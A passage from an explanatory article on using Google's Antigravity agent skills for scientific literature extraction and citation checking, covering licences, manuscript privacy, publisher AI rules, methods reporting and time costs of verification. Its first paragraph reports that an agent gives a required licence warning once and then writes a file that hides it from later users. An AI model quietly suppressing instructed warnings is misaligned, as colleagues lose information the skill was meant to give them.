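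Google DeepMind's skill for searching Europe PMC tells the agent to warn the user to check the licence of every paper it retrieves. The agent gives this warning once and creates a file to record this, so a colleague who later uses the same copy of the skill won't see the warning. A licence column in the table would be more dependable, and would help if the group later wants to publish the dataset with excerpts from the papers.

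### Unpublished manuscripts

Dataset Curator works mostly with published papers, but Citation Checker needs the author's own text, which may contain unpublished results or confidential patient information.

Google's additional terms for Antigravity let the company store users' "interactions" and use them to develop its products and machine learning technologies. Employees and contractors may read these interactions. Users can turn off this use in the settings and ask for deletion by email. If they choose another company's model as the main one, that company's terms also apply. These details come from a version of the terms that predates the December change on calling Antigravity from other software, so an author should read the current terms before uploading a manuscript.

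The terms don't mention manuscripts, and it isn't clear how much the opt-out covers. In *Data privacy for commercial use*, a thread on Google's developer forum, j1251 asked whether the setting gives the same protection as a business account. Someone replied for the Antigravity team that turning off "Enable telemetry" stops the collection of interaction data. Other users then asked Google to confirm that this also keeps their prompts and files out of model training and human review. One noted that two months had passed without a reply, and the thread has no later answer from Google. The documentation, which a user posted in *Antigravity data training opt out*, describes only what happens when the setting is on.

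Access through an institution offers clearer protection. For people who use Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise or certain Workspace subscriptions, the agreement their administrator accepted applies instead of Google's additional terms. Google Cloud says its customers get its standard data privacy protections. But these protections don't make a manuscript private within the institution. SecurityBrief Asia reports that administrators can turn on audit logs that record prompts and the agent's responses.

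An author without such an account can reduce the risk by uploading only the sentences that contain citations, with enough context to make them clear. Most of these sentences are in the introduction and discussion, so the author can often leave out the results. Any co-authors should agree to this first. A scientist reviewing someone else's manuscript should not upload it without the journal's permission.

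### What publishers require

Major publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, adopted rules in 2023 that bar AI tools from authorship and hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper. The rules also require authors to disclose many uses of AI, though generally not for spelling and grammar. Journals' rules differ and change often, so authors should read the current instructions before submitting.

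Google's terms offer no warranty on its skills and make the user solely responsible for deciding whether a skill suits the task. If Dataset Curator puts a wrong value in a published table, the authors, not Google, will have to correct the paper.

Extraction by an agent is part of how the scientist produced the data, so it belongs in the methods section. A useful description would give the skill, the model, the date of the run, the schema and the search terms. It would also give the size of the random sample and the number of errors in it, so readers can judge the table for themselves.

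### Is the checking worth the time?

Scientists already spend a noticeable part of the time they save with AI checking its output. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

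In the survey, about 44% of the scientists also said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Google and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collaborated on the study, and its three lead researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind. Google has an interest in showing that AI saves time, so the seven-hour figure calls for caution, although the finding about checking is less flattering. The figures are also the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

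In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the size of this "verification tax" was one of the findings that surprised him most. He does not expect it to disappear as models improve, because expert judgement and repeated experiments are central to science. The effort required depends on the field. Checking a predicted protein function can take a laboratory experiment, while checking a table cell takes only the paper it came from. Literature tools should therefore be among the easier kinds of AI to check, though a new pattern in the finished table may still need an experiment to confirm it.

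The imaginary project with 100 papers and 2,000 values gives a rough idea of the balance. Entering the values by hand would take 100 hours. If the table has four columns, three of them important, the checks might take this long:

| Check | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Five papers by hand, 100 values at 3 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Random samples | 100 values from each important column, at 30 seconds each | 2.5 |
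| Extreme and repeated values | 60 values at 30 seconds each | 0.5 |
| Missed values | Ten papers read in full, at 20 minutes each | 3.3 |
| Total | | 11.3 |

The scientist would save almost 90 hours. If the samples contained too many errors, checking every value would take another 17 hours, but the whole job would still take less than a third of the time it would take by hand. The search for missed papers isn't in the table because a scientist working by hand would have to do it too.

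With only 12 papers, the agent would save roughly three and a half hours, minus any time spent installing the tool and learning to use it. Entering the papers' 240 values by hand would take 12 hours. With the agent, the schema test would still take five hours, and reading the other seven papers in full and checking all their values would take about three and a half more.

If comparing one claim with its source takes five minutes, checking all 200 citations in the manuscript would take almost 17 hours. Checking only the 34 flagged citations and 40 of the others would take about six hours, but would probably leave a few errors in the text.
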